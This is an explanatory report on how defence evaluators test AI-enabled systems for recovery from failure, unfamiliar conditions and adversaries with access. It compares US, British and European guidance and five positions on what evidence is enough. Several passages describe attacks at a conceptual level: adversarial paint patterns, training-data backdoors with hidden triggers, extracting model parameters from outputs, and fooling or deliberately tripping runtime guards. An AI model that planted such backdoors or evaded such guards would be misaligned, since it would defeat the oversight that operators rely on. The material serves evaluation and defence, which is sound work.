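# Questions for evaluating AI in defence systems: recovery from failure, unfamiliar conditions and adversaries with access

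## The three questions, where they come from and what their terms mean

Test and evaluation is the military practice of gathering data on how a system behaves and judging the data against stated criteria. Armed forces developed its methods on aircraft, guns and radios. The National Academies describe two traditional parts of this work in the US Air Force. Developmental testing helps engineers with the design and checks it against technical specifications, while operational testing concerns tactics and operating concepts.

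An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle, sensor or software tool in which a trained model does part of the work. The older methods suit such systems poorly because the model learns its behaviour from a large set of examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. Developers build the system, and an evaluator, who may be a person or an office, judges the test evidence. A separate authority decides whether to field the system, which means putting it into operational use.

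In an invented example, a small reconnaissance drone carries a camera and a model that draws boxes around vehicles in the video and labels each one a truck, a tank or a civilian car. The contractor trained the model on aerial images, mostly from a dry region in summer. The model finds 92 percent of the vehicles in images from the same collection that the contractor held back from training.

That figure leaves three questions open. The first is how the system recovers after a failure. If glare washes out the picture for four seconds while the drone follows a column of trucks, the evaluator needs to know whether detection resumes by itself, whether the operator has to restart something, and whether wrong labels stay on the map in the meantime. The second is how the system performs in conditions it was not trained on, such as snow, dusk or a different camera. The third is how it holds up against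 an adversary who knows it and has access to it. An opponent might shoot down a drone, copy the model from its memory and look for a paint pattern that makes the model label a tank as a car.

### The 2024 guidance

The questions appear most directly in test guidance of April 2024 from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The office announced the guidance on 20 May as a set of four frameworks, one each for the model with its data and algorithms, the people who work with it, its integration into a larger system, and its performance in realistic operations (CDAO, 2024). It wrote them for testers, especially those who draft or assess test strategies. The frameworks are advisory, so a programme manager who skips a question breaks no rule. CDAO presented them as a first step, with more detailed guidebooks and "codebooks" to follow.

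Part of the guidance consists of one-page sheets, each covering a single topic and ending with a section headed "What should you ask?". The format suits a tester who is not a machine learning specialist and needs questions to raise in a meeting with a contractor. However, the sheets are too short to specify which answers would be good enough.

The robustness sheet concerns performance in conditions that differ from those in training. The training distribution is the range and mix of conditions represented in the data a model learned from. For the drone, this would be dry ground, summer light, and certain altitudes and vehicle types, in certain proportions. The proportions matter because a model can learn little about snow from eleven snow scenes among thousands of desert ones. An input unlike those in the training distribution is called out-of-distribution.

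Robustness in the CDAO's sense covers two kinds of change. Natural robustness is performance under changes that nobody intends, such as fog, a worn sensor or an unfamiliar landscape. Adversarial robustness is performance under changes that an attacker makes to cause an error. A model can have one without the other, because snow degrades a picture independently of the model's particular weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for those weaknesses. Good results in a hundred weather conditions are therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform against a paint pattern designed to cause an error.

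To learn about the attacker, an evaluator needs a red team (testers who act as the adversary) and a threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change). A threat model for the invented drone might say that the opponent wants its tanks to pass as cars, has a captured drone, can repaint and cover its own vehicles, and cannot touch the contractor's training data. If the opponent also had the model's internals, especially its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it could mount a white-box attack. Without them it would be limited to a black-box attack, in which it could only send inputs and watch outputs. The phrase "knows it and has access to it" in the adversary question therefore covers a range of situations, and a test result means little unless the tester says which one the red team played.

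Resilience is the subject of a separate sheet. The CDAO uses the word for the way a model or system returns to the desired performance after an event that degraded it. Robustness is about how far performance falls, while resilience is about whether and how it recovers. Suppose two hypothetical detectors meet the same fog. Detector A falls from 92 percent to 70 percent and stays there until the contractor delivers a retrained version three weeks later. Detector B falls to 40 percent, but its operator loads a different model and it is back at 90 percent within ten minutes. Detector A is more robust and detector B is more resilient, and which one a commander should prefer depends on what happens on the ground during those ten minutes.

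The question about recovering from errors appears on both sheets, though by these definitions it belongs under resilience. The overlap is reasonable, because some recovery looks like robustness. If a detector loses a truck for three frames and finds it again in the fourth, it has recovered from an error, but most engineers would call that robustness because nobody had to step in and overall performance hardly changed. Restoring a system after a crash or an attack is a different kind of recovery, which involves people, spare software and procedures. An evaluator who asks only "how does it recover from errors?" may get an answer about the lost frames when the question was about the crash, so it helps to specify which kind of recovery is meant.

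Three further sheets, on uncertainty, drift and classification models, bear on the same questions.

Uncertainty concerns the confidence score that many models attach to an output. If the drone's model gives 100 detections a score of 0.9 and about 90 of them turn out correct, its scores are well calibrated at that level. An operator can then use a low score as a warning. But calibration measured on summer images may not hold over snow, where the operator would most want the warning.

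Drift is a change in a model's performance over time as its environment or data change, even if its software stays the same. It may be gradual, as when an opponent replaces its truck fleet over two years, or sudden, as when every vehicle gets new netting in a week. Because of drift, a single evaluation can't settle the question about unfamiliar conditions, and somebody has to keep checking. Gradual drift also makes the recovery question harder to answer, since a slow decline has no obvious moment of failure from which to measure recovery time.

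A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which errors it makes. Testers therefore measure recall and precision separately. For a model that identifies tanks, recall is the share of real tanks it labels as tanks, and precision is the share of its "tank" labels that are right. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical chemical-agent detector whose contractor earns incentives for catching attacks. Training therefore penalises missed attacks heavily, which increases false alarms, and troops may eventually find the device unusable. A claim that a classifier "keeps its performance" in new conditions should cover both measures, because recall can hold steady while precision falls sharply.

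Much current discussion of AI concerns agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. The drone's detector only labels frames, so it is not an agent. If the contractor added a language model that read the detections, ordered a second pass over a suspicious barn and filed a report, that model would be an agent, and all three questions would become broader. A wrong label could stay in memory and affect a decision several steps later, so recovery would mean finding and undoing the consequences as well as correcting the label. Defence documents often use the word "agent" more loosely. The Department of Defense quotes an Air Force and MIT guide that defines autonomy as delegating a task to "an agent or machine" and treats AI as one way of getting the task done. The Department leaves fuller treatment of autonomous systems to a separate guidebook and of generative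 AI to later editions.

### Why ordinary testing falls short

Testing conventional equipment works without trying every condition because testers can reason from the conditions they tried to those they left out. The Department of Defense says this requires them to be able to describe the operating envelope (the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant for use), interpolate between test points, and extrapolate beyond the tested region. It concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for learned models, because no underlying theory predicts their behaviour well enough to support these steps.

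A little arithmetic shows how much interpolation depends on such a theory. Suppose testers find that the drone detects 94 percent of vehicles from 500 metres and 90 percent from 1,500 metres, and want to know about 1,000 metres without flying there. Write p(x) for the detection rate at altitude x. If engineers know a limit L on how fast the rate can change, so that

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for any two altitudes x and y, then the two tests fix a range for everything in between. With L at one percentage point per 100 metres, the rate at 1,000 metres is at least 94 − 5 = 89 percent and at most 90 + 5 = 95 percent. With L at ten points per 100 metres, the same two tests guarantee only 44 percent. The flights have not changed. All that has changed is what the engineers know about the system apart from the flights, and for a learned model they often have no trustworthy value of L at all.

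Extrapolation is worse off, because there is no second test point on the far side to hold the estimate in.

Physical systems also have points where performance changes sharply, but engineers know where to look for them. The Department of Defense gives two examples: the behaviour of aircraft and shells changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication becomes much harder as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. In most cases nobody can predict where a machine-learning model has such points. Regions of poor performance can appear intermittently in the middle of the model's envelope, between two conditions that both tested well, as well as at its edge.

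The Department of Defense warns that standard experimental designs, because they assume smooth behaviour, tend to overestimate how predictable an AI system is and to miss its worst cases. Adding test points is only a limited help. Ten factors (such as altitude, light, season and terrain) at five settings each make 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and many of the changes that disrupt a model are not on any tester's list of factors. Some models are also brittle, meaning that a very small change in input can flip the output. A team that flies the same route an hour later gets different pixels, so it may be unable to reproduce the failure it saw.

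Retraining also matters because a test result describes the version tested, and developers of learned systems expect to keep replacing versions.

Testing is still useful. The Department of Defense recommends measuring average and worst-case performance with different methods. Conventional statistical designs may be enough for the average. For the worst case, it suggests a search that uses the results of each test to choose the next, to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". A mathematical proof can sometimes put a bound on a model's worst error, but a search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out, because a different search or a larger budget might find some. Evaluators therefore increasingly ask for an assurance case, which sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. That argument has to justify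 conclusions about untested conditions, which evaluators used to draw by interpolating between test results.

### Three other lists

Besides the CDAO's sheets, the Pentagon's developmental testers, the British defence ministry and a European working group have each published a list of questions for evaluators to ask, and the lists have different gaps.

The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 contains 31 main questions in four steps: evaluate the data, evaluate the model, characterise the system with the model inside it, and track the system after fielding. The department says that not every programme will need to answer every question. This list is the strongest on matters that come before any of the CDAO's three questions. These include whether the data cover the domain in which the system will operate, whether anyone has examined them for poisoning (the deliberate corruption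 of training data), and whether the government has a contractual right to see them. Without that right, an evaluator cannot establish the training distribution, and so cannot say which conditions lie outside it. The fourth step also covers money and staff, including whether the people and equipment needed for retraining will still be available after fielding.

The table has no entry for recovery itself. The nearest entries concern runtime monitoring, which should detect and prevent undesired behaviour, and metrics for deciding when to retrain. The guidebook does describe runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor hands control from the model to a simpler and more dependable backup. Binding policy is stricter. The Department of Defense notes that, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, Directive 3000.09 requires a demonstration that people can reprogram the system in time to correct unintended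 behaviour. This is effectively a recovery requirement, but it concerns repair by engineers and does not help a crew in the middle of a mission.

The guidebook covers adversaries only briefly because the department left AI-specific cyber risks to a forthcoming edition of its cyber test guidebook. It repeats the CDAO's advice to build test cases from a system threat model, with the caution that such models usually take considerable expertise and money to develop and keep current.

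Two smaller American checklists cover some of these gaps. The *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit, has testers check robustness against natural and adversarial perturbations, attack, drift, poisoning, human error and malicious use. It also includes a question on whether the devices in a swarm have been tested together. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) includes a question directly relevant to recovery, on whether the programme has the capability and procedures to swap the model. Detector B above recovered in ten minutes because someone had arranged for such a swap.

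A British Ministry of Defence principle requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and to perform as expected within acceptable parameters, which the ministry must keep reviewing, particularly as systems learn or move to new contexts. Published discussion cards, produced with the government laboratory Dstl, explain these terms. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* defines reliability as consistent performance within set operating parameters, robustness as the ability to cope with anything outside them, and security as protection against threats such as data breaches and adversarial attacks. The cards are a training aid and, according to their disclaimer, do not replace an ethical risk assessment or JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI.

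The cards raise two points that the American tables omit or cover only briefly. *Measuring Reliability* ties the pass mark to the consequences of failure, including loss of life and breaches of international law, so a detector that only sorts archive footage could pass with an error rate that would rule it out for choosing targets. *Measuring Robustness* warns about adaptation itself. A system should have a response ready for unexpected input, such as switching to a safe mode or calling a human operator, but that response must stay within intended behaviour because the recovery mechanism can also surprise users. *Measuring Security* adds espionage and misuse to cyberattack. The cards on robustness and reliability call for a fallback but set no time limit for returning to normal service.

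The properties annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) defines each property and, where the working group had one, gives a metric. It is most specific about time. Resilience means recovering operational condition quickly after an incident, and its metric is mean time to recovery. Recoverability is a separate entry that covers restoring the affected data and the desired state of the system. For reliability, the annex lists five things to evaluate: performance on data like the training data, performance on data that differ somewhat, the ability to identify data that differ greatly, the quality of the confidence estimates, and robustness to adversarially altered inputs. This list divides the question about unfamiliar conditions into parts a tester can measure. The third item, identifying unfamiliar inputs, is easy to overlook. The working group took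 the list from "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability", an article by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The annex covers the adversary with access less well. Its closest entry is "AI self-protection", which covers disclosure, reverse engineering and misuse, but the working group wrote "None" under metrics. It also wrote "None" for sovereignty, the question of whether a technology leaves member states in proper control. The American and British lists have no counterpart to that question. The European documents as a whole do not ignore attackers, because a companion annex on risk assessment from the European Defence Agency covers security risks. The documents also have official standing, since EU defence ministries approved the agency's main white paper in December 2024, five months before publication.

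The lists also use the same words for different things.

| Source | Robustness | Return after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO guidance | Performance outside the training conditions, whether the change is natural or an attacker's | Resilience: return to the desired performance after a degrading event |
| Department of Defense | Avoiding "unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context" | No glossary entry |
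| *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* | Handling inputs outside the intended design "without failing catastrophically" | Falls under robustness, through fail-safe mechanisms |
| European Defence Agency | Maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances" | Resilience, with recoverability as a separate property |

The choice of definition can decide the result. Suppose the invented detector falls from 92 percent to 70 percent in fog, and the mission needs at least 60 percent. Under the European definition, the detector is not robust, because it did not maintain its level. Under the Pentagon guidebook's definition, it is robust, at least in fog, because 70 percent is acceptable. It would probably pass under the British card, since nothing catastrophic happened. The CDAO's definition gives a measurement, a loss of 22 points, but no pass or fail.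 A contractor could use any of these definitions to justify writing "robust" in a report, so the evaluator has to set the definition and the 60 percent minimum before the test flights begin.

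## Five views on what counts as a sufficient answer

After fixing the definitions and the pass mark, an evaluator still has to decide how much evidence to demand, and of what kind. People who work on military AI disagree about this, and most published positions belong to one of five groups: test authorities, security researchers, safety engineers who favour runtime assurance, advocates of fast fielding, and critics who think general-purpose models are unfit for safety-critical use. The groups overlap, and some testers share most of the security researchers' worries.

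### Test authorities

A detailed statement of the testers' case comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI does not change the essence of testing. A tester still has to identify the system's tasks, measurable outcomes for those tasks, the conditions likely to affect them, and a set of test points that supports inferences across those conditions. AI changes how well the usual techniques work at each step. The inferences are the hardest part, because testers of a learned model have so little basis for interpolating between test points.

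Porter and colleagues' remedy is for testers to obtain a model of what drives the system's decisions, check it against the system's behaviour, and only then use it to reason about untested conditions. Suppose the invented drone detector finds trucks on twenty roads. From that result alone, testers learn only about those roads. But if they also know that the detector relies heavily on the shadow beneath a vehicle, they can predict trouble under thick cloud without a test flight in those conditions. Obtaining such a model takes legal rights as well as technique. Porter and colleagues report that contractors' proprietary claims had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers.

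Testers also want to start early. The Department of Defense guidebook, which Christopher Collins signed as director of developmental test, recommends that test teams join a project at the beginning, because every new version of a learned model needs evaluation. It also recommends that they check whether a workable test programme could produce the evidence needed for each requirement. A requirement that a detector should "work in all weather" would fail that check, since no programme could test every kind of weather. Testing then continues throughout the system's life as a "campaign of learning". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly has phases for preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. It aims for both speed and rigour, and attributes the slow adoption of many AI tools partly to uncertainty about how to test and assure them.

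Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. For these, Porter and colleagues propose a process similar to the training of medical residents. Developers train all the skills, but testers first certify only the least risky one. The system then uses that skill under supervision and records what it would have done with the riskier ones. The drone might begin by mapping vehicles for an operator who checks every label, while logging which vehicles it would have nominated as targets. If those nominations prove sound, the testers allow the next step.

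For unfamiliar conditions, a test authority would accept results from across the operating envelope, together with a validated explanation of why they also apply to untested conditions. For recovery, it would accept timed results from staged failures and a funded plan for monitoring the system after fielding. For adversaries with access, Porter and colleagues suggest moving away from fixed lists of exploits and instead measuring how quickly opponents can develop new exploits and how quickly the system's developers can counter them.

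The testers accept that comprehensive testing is out of reach and claim only that structured evidence can be good enough for a decision. Porter and colleagues add that many systems are already in use and that testers "cannot wait for perfect solutions". Testers may not even know which systems to examine. When the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, it received no responses, although by its own count there were several hundred.

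### Security researchers

A test score is an average over inputs that the tester picked, in proportions that the tester chose. An opponent picks differently. Write L(x) for the model's error on an input x, D for the mix of conditions in the test, and A(x) for everything the opponent is able to turn x into. An ordinary test estimates the average error,

E[L(x)], with x drawn from D,

while someone who expects an attack wants to know

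E[max L(x′)], with x drawn from D and x′ the worst input in A(x).

The second quantity can be very large when the first is small. Suppose an opponent can choose among fifty paint patterns. The detector recognises 95 percent of tanks painted in forty-nine of them and 5 percent of tanks painted in the fiftieth, for an average of 93.2 percent across the patterns. An opponent with a captured drone tries all fifty in a workshop and paints every tank in the fiftieth pattern, so the detector then finds one tank in twenty. Flying more tests with randomly chosen patterns is a poor way to discover this weakness, because each flight has a 2 percent chance of using that pattern, and real opponents have far more than fifty options.

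The set A(x) defines the threat model mathematically. A worst-case result applies only to changes in that set, so if a red team may repaint vehicles but not cover them, its tests don't show how the system handles covered vehicles.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023) makes the same case in military terms. An opponent kept out of the computers by cyber defences can still attack through camouflage, concealment and deception. The report describes backdoor attacks as particularly insidious. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular marking on a roof. Nobody can test against every trigger, and attackers have techniques for hiding triggers from people and software. A backdoored model would also score well on ordinary test data, so a good score is no evidence against a backdoor.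 The US government has funded research on both problems. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) lists a programme on deception at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and one on trojans (hidden backdoors) at IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies.

Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and other researchers have published attacks that work through a model's data supply or its outputs. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) draw on this work to argue that keeping weights secret gives little protection, since an attacker can recover training data and model parameters from predictions alone. If they are right, testers who assume an attacker knows nothing about the model may underestimate the risk.

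On the adversary question, people in this group would accept the worst result that a capable red team could obtain under a stated threat model, with the team's time and budget on record. In unfamiliar conditions, too, the weakest region of the envelope matters more than the average, because an enemy that learns the detector is weak at dusk can move its tanks at dusk. For recovery, the National Academies committee suggests that testers make the model fail on purpose, through a simulated backdoor, and check whether the monitoring system detects the failure. Testers can do this without guessing the trigger a real attacker would use.

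The committee acknowledges that testers can check a system against threats red teams have uncovered only to the extent that those threats are detectable. Testing on held-out data remains useful against attacks that lower overall performance. Older threats, such as software flaws and insiders, often outweigh the new ones, so breaking into the surrounding software or network may be a larger risk than fooling the model. A red team that spends its whole budget on fooling the model with paint may therefore have prepared for the less likely attack.

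### Safety engineers who favour runtime assurance

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, think that evaluators increasingly examine the wrong thing. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they criticise the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they say is the opposite of what assurance requires. Engineers have traditionally assumed that a component will fail and asked whether the system stays safe when it does. A self-driving car or a drone acts on a picture of its surroundings built by a learned component. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of that picture, so safety has to come from guards around the component and from several layers of defence.

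Some arithmetic supports their pessimism about testing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite the standard in commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is

e^(−λT).

To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate λ is below one in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, because that is how long it takes for the chance of seeing no failures at λ = 10⁻⁹ to fall to 0.05. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log those hours. Few military systems have to meet the airliner standard, but even a rate of one in 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 failure-free hours. The calculation also assumes that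 conditions stay the same and that nobody retrains the model in the meantime.

Runtime assurance avoids the problem by having engineers verify the monitor and its simple backup instead of the model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it each time the controller changes. This makes the approach very attractive to a force that wants to update its models often.

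Engineers in this group can answer the question about recovery most directly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires guards that detect a possible exit from the permitted operating region and a recovery action that brings the system back. Evidence that both work would satisfy these engineers, even if the model inside remained poor. For unfamiliar conditions such as snow, they would care more about whether the guard still works than about how well the detector does. If an adversary fools the model, the guard limits the damage, provided that the adversary cannot also fool or disable the guard. An adversary who understands the guard might still trigger it deliberately, so that the drone stays safe but keeps turning for home and never finishes a search.

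Hobbs and colleagues accept that the method still requires some confidence in the main controller and does not suit every system. Its guarantees also depend on a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves, and become invalid if the real vehicle departs significantly from that model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that a guard may make the learned component less effective by constraining it too much. Its worked example keeps machine learning out of the guards because it might make them impossible to verify.

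That last choice limits what a guard can do. Conventional software can compare the drone's altitude with a terrain map, but to check whether a "car" is really a tank, the guard would have to recognise tanks, which is the task that needed machine learning in the first place.

### Advocates of fast fielding

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait. He makes this case mainly in a memorandum of 9 January, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, won by the side that learns faster, and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. He wants officials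 to approach trade-offs between speed and risk as if the country were at war.

Part of Hegseth's reasoning is that commercial models grow smarter and more robust every day, and he wants new ones in use within 30 days of public release. If he is right about the pace, a year of careful testing produces good evidence about an obsolete model, and soldiers waiting for the results go without a better one.

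The other part concerns learning. The Department of War intends to measure success through continuous field experimentation, with operators reporting on a tool within days of getting it and receiving updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Hegseth made a similar demand of the whole acquisition system in a companion memorandum, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. There is a serious argument that field use provides evidence that testing would miss. A test range contains only the conditions its designers thought to include. Crews using the drone in three regions for a month would meet mud, smoke and improvised netting that no test plan mentioned. Opponents also have little reason to reveal a countermeasure before the drone is in the field.

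The memorandum argues from military advantage and does not count lives lost to delay, though an argument based on those lives is easy to make. Suppose patrols will pass 100 ambushes during an extra year of testing, and soldiers would spot 50 of them unaided or 70 with a mediocre detector. Waiting for a better test result then means they miss 20 more ambushes. The calculation holds only if soldiers keep looking as carefully once they have the detector, and if its false alarms don't lead them to shoot at the wrong people.

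Outside government, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues for adoption at scale using more routine examples, such as drafting contracts, predicting maintenance problems and finding supply risks early. It warns that as the workforce shrinks, there could be too few people to keep using the old methods and no AI to take over. The argument is strong for such tasks because a person can usually correct a bad draft contract, but it is harder to apply to selecting targets, where nobody can undo a mistake.

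Hegseth does not take up the three questions one by one, but his reasoning implies answers. Reports from operators would show how a model performs in unfamiliar conditions. Recovery would mean a short interval between a reported fault and a corrected version. Against an adversary, the answer would be to change faster than the attacker. A simple model shows what this last answer requires. Suppose an opponent needs *a* days to find a new exploit, and the developers then need *d* days to close it, after which the opponent starts again. The system is exposed for a share of the time equal to

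d / (a + d).

With *a* at 20 and *d* at 10, the system is exposed a third of the time. Halving the developers' delay to 5 days reduces the exposure to a fifth. If the opponent then learns to find exploits in 5 days, exposure rises to half. Porter and colleagues want testers to measure both the opponent's speed and the developers' speed, so the claim that fast updating protects a system can be tested. These figures assume that the developers notice the exploit as soon as the opponent uses it.

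The phrase "imperfect alignment" is an admission that the models carry risks. The Department of War also orders its AI office to set criteria for robust experimentation, and its new barrier-removal board can waive only non-statutory requirements. War on the Rocks reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 went further and named assurance as one of its four pillars. The article favours faster adoption and calls the removal of many barriers long overdue, but it argues that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it.

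### Critics of general-purpose models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in particular to foundation models. These are large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that evaluators cannot judge whether a system is safe enough until society has decided how much risk it will accept.

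Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that elected and accountable bodies decide what level is acceptable. He held this view even though he did not oppose weapons and developed his methods during an arms race. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people already accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West find no agreed figure of this kind for military AI, and they argue that AI companies have supplied their own standards in its absence.

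They draw a demanding comparison with established practice, in which engineers grade protective functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. A level 1 function may fail on 1 to 10 percent of the occasions when it is needed, and a level 4 function on no more than 0.01 percent. If a convoy relied on the invented drone to warn of vehicles, a detection rate of 92 percent would put the drone at level 1. In fog, where the rate is 70 percent, it would fail too often to qualify even for level 1.

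Khlaaf and Myers West also reject general benchmarks as evidence. An aviation authority certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, and has no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. By the same logic, a high score on puzzles does not justify using a model in target acquisition. They accuse AI companies of borrowing terms from safety engineering and changing their meaning. A safety case, for instance, is traditionally an assurance case that a system is safe in one application and one defined environment. A company's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" specifies no application and no acceptable probability. An officer who sees the familiar term may approve a system believing that it meets military standards.

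Khlaaf and Myers West make two further arguments that bear on the case for fast fielding. They reject average human performance as the pass mark because AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably. That would rule out the ambush calculation above, which compares soldiers with and without a detector. They also warn that errors accumulate when one tool feeds another. If four linked tools each handle 90 percent of cases correctly and their errors are independent, all four are right in only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of cases.

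Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that general-purpose models cannot currently meet the standard for safety-critical use, and names reliability, human interpretability and the ability to intervene in a model's workings during operation as the main obstacles. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) observes that frontier laboratories set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions. Khlaaf thinks the public argument over human oversight and companies' "red lines" distracts from a more basic problem, the technology's inaccuracy.

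These critics would accept an answer only if it covered a named use, was judged against a threshold set in advance, and came from an assessor independent of the vendor. For unfamiliar conditions, they would want evidence from the environment where the system will be used, because they hold that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data and that war keeps producing such tasks. For recovery, they would want a hazard analysis that traces the consequences of each failure and shows that the safeguards reduce the risk below the threshold. For adversaries with access, Khlaaf and colleagues demand traceability, meaning a record of all the data, labour and software that went into the model. They doubt that such a record is possible for commercial models trained on material from across the web.

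They make substantial concessions. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades. If forces had to wait for that agreement, their demand would amount to a long ban on foundation models in critical roles, though Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that military safety standards already contain thresholds that evaluators could apply now. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a model built only for military use would still be inaccurate and could still leak data through its outputs. Khlaaf also told the news site DefenseScoop that some experimental and research projects might not need formal testing, in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished.

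### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, and no measurement can settle how many deaths a society should accept or who should decide. But much of it depends on facts.

The most important disagreement is over how far performance carries over from tested conditions to untested ones. Testers need it to carry over fairly well, at least once they understand how a model makes its decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West state that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data. The National Academies committee makes the milder claim that models do not generalise well to novel data. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, evaluators can learn very little from a test campaign about conditions it did not sample. If the milder claim is correct, they need to measure how much performance drops, and the drop may be tolerable for some tasks.

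People also disagree about how often anyone notices a failure. Learning from use depends on noticing failures, and so does any monitor that triggers a recovery. An operator will report a frozen screen, but a tank that the drone has labelled as a car may stay marked as a car on the map until the tank fires. If it drives away instead, the developers never receive a report. The committee adds that models cannot robustly detect when data are unfamiliar. If most serious failures go unnoticed, field experience will make a system look better than it is, and adding users will not correct this.

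Advocates of fast fielding expect developers to outpace attackers, while security researchers expect new attacks to keep coming. The National Academies committee predicts that individual attacks will evolve rapidly and that more comprehensive defences will follow, as happened with attacks on networks in the early 2000s. That forecast gives both sides some support, and how much it gives each depends on how long the first stage lasts. The safety engineers' case depends on how many dangerous errors a guard can catch without learned perception of its own. Such a guard may catch most errors that would lead to collisions with terrain, but almost no misidentifications of vehicles.

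Hegseth treats testing as one of the things that slow adoption, but War on the Rocks attributes much of the delay to other causes: a single security authorisation can take twelve to eighteen months, and a new engineer's clearance most of a year. If those figures are typical, cutting tests would save less time than the strategy implies. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lower thresholds would themselves weaken the United States against China, by filling US forces with systems that fail or that an enemy can exploit. Both they and Hegseth are predicting who gains from haste, and both offer far more argument than measurement.

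## How well does the model perform in conditions it was not trained on?

Testers can partly measure how well performance carries over to untested conditions, but they first have to establish what has changed. A model learns from pairs of an input x, such as a picture, and a label y, such as "tank". Statisticians write the distribution of these pairs as P(x, y), and different parts of it can change.

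Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the probability of each label given the picture, P(y | x), does not. For example, snow can hide a truck's wheels and soften its outline, but the correct label is still "truck". The same is true when the camera looks straight down instead of at an angle. A new vehicle type is a harder case, because the model may have no correct label to give. If the invented drone's model has labels only for trucks, tanks and cars, it will label an unfamiliar rocket launcher as one of those three or miss it altogether.

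In label shift, the mix of classes, P(y), changes while each class looks the same. Suppose the drone's model labels 90 percent of tanks as tanks and mistakes 5 percent of cars for tanks. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 cars, it produces 90 correct "tank" labels and 5 false ones, for a precision of 95 percent. On a city road with 10 tanks and 990 cars, it produces 9 correct labels and about 50 false ones, so precision falls to 15 percent even though the model recognises each type of vehicle as well as it did on the range.

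The relation between input and label can also change, which is called concept shift. Suppose every white pickup in the contractor's images was civilian, and a militia then starts moving its fighters in white pickups. The pictures look the same but the correct label is different, so P(y | x) has changed.

If only the class mix has changed, a tester can calculate the new precision from old results, as above, provided someone can estimate the new proportions. The tester needs new images if the inputs have changed, and new labels from people who know what the militia is doing if the relation between images and labels has changed. A winter offensive could bring all of these changes at once.

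### The Air Force targeting model

The best-known military example is an experimental target recognition program that the US Air Force tested in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the test that December, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data.

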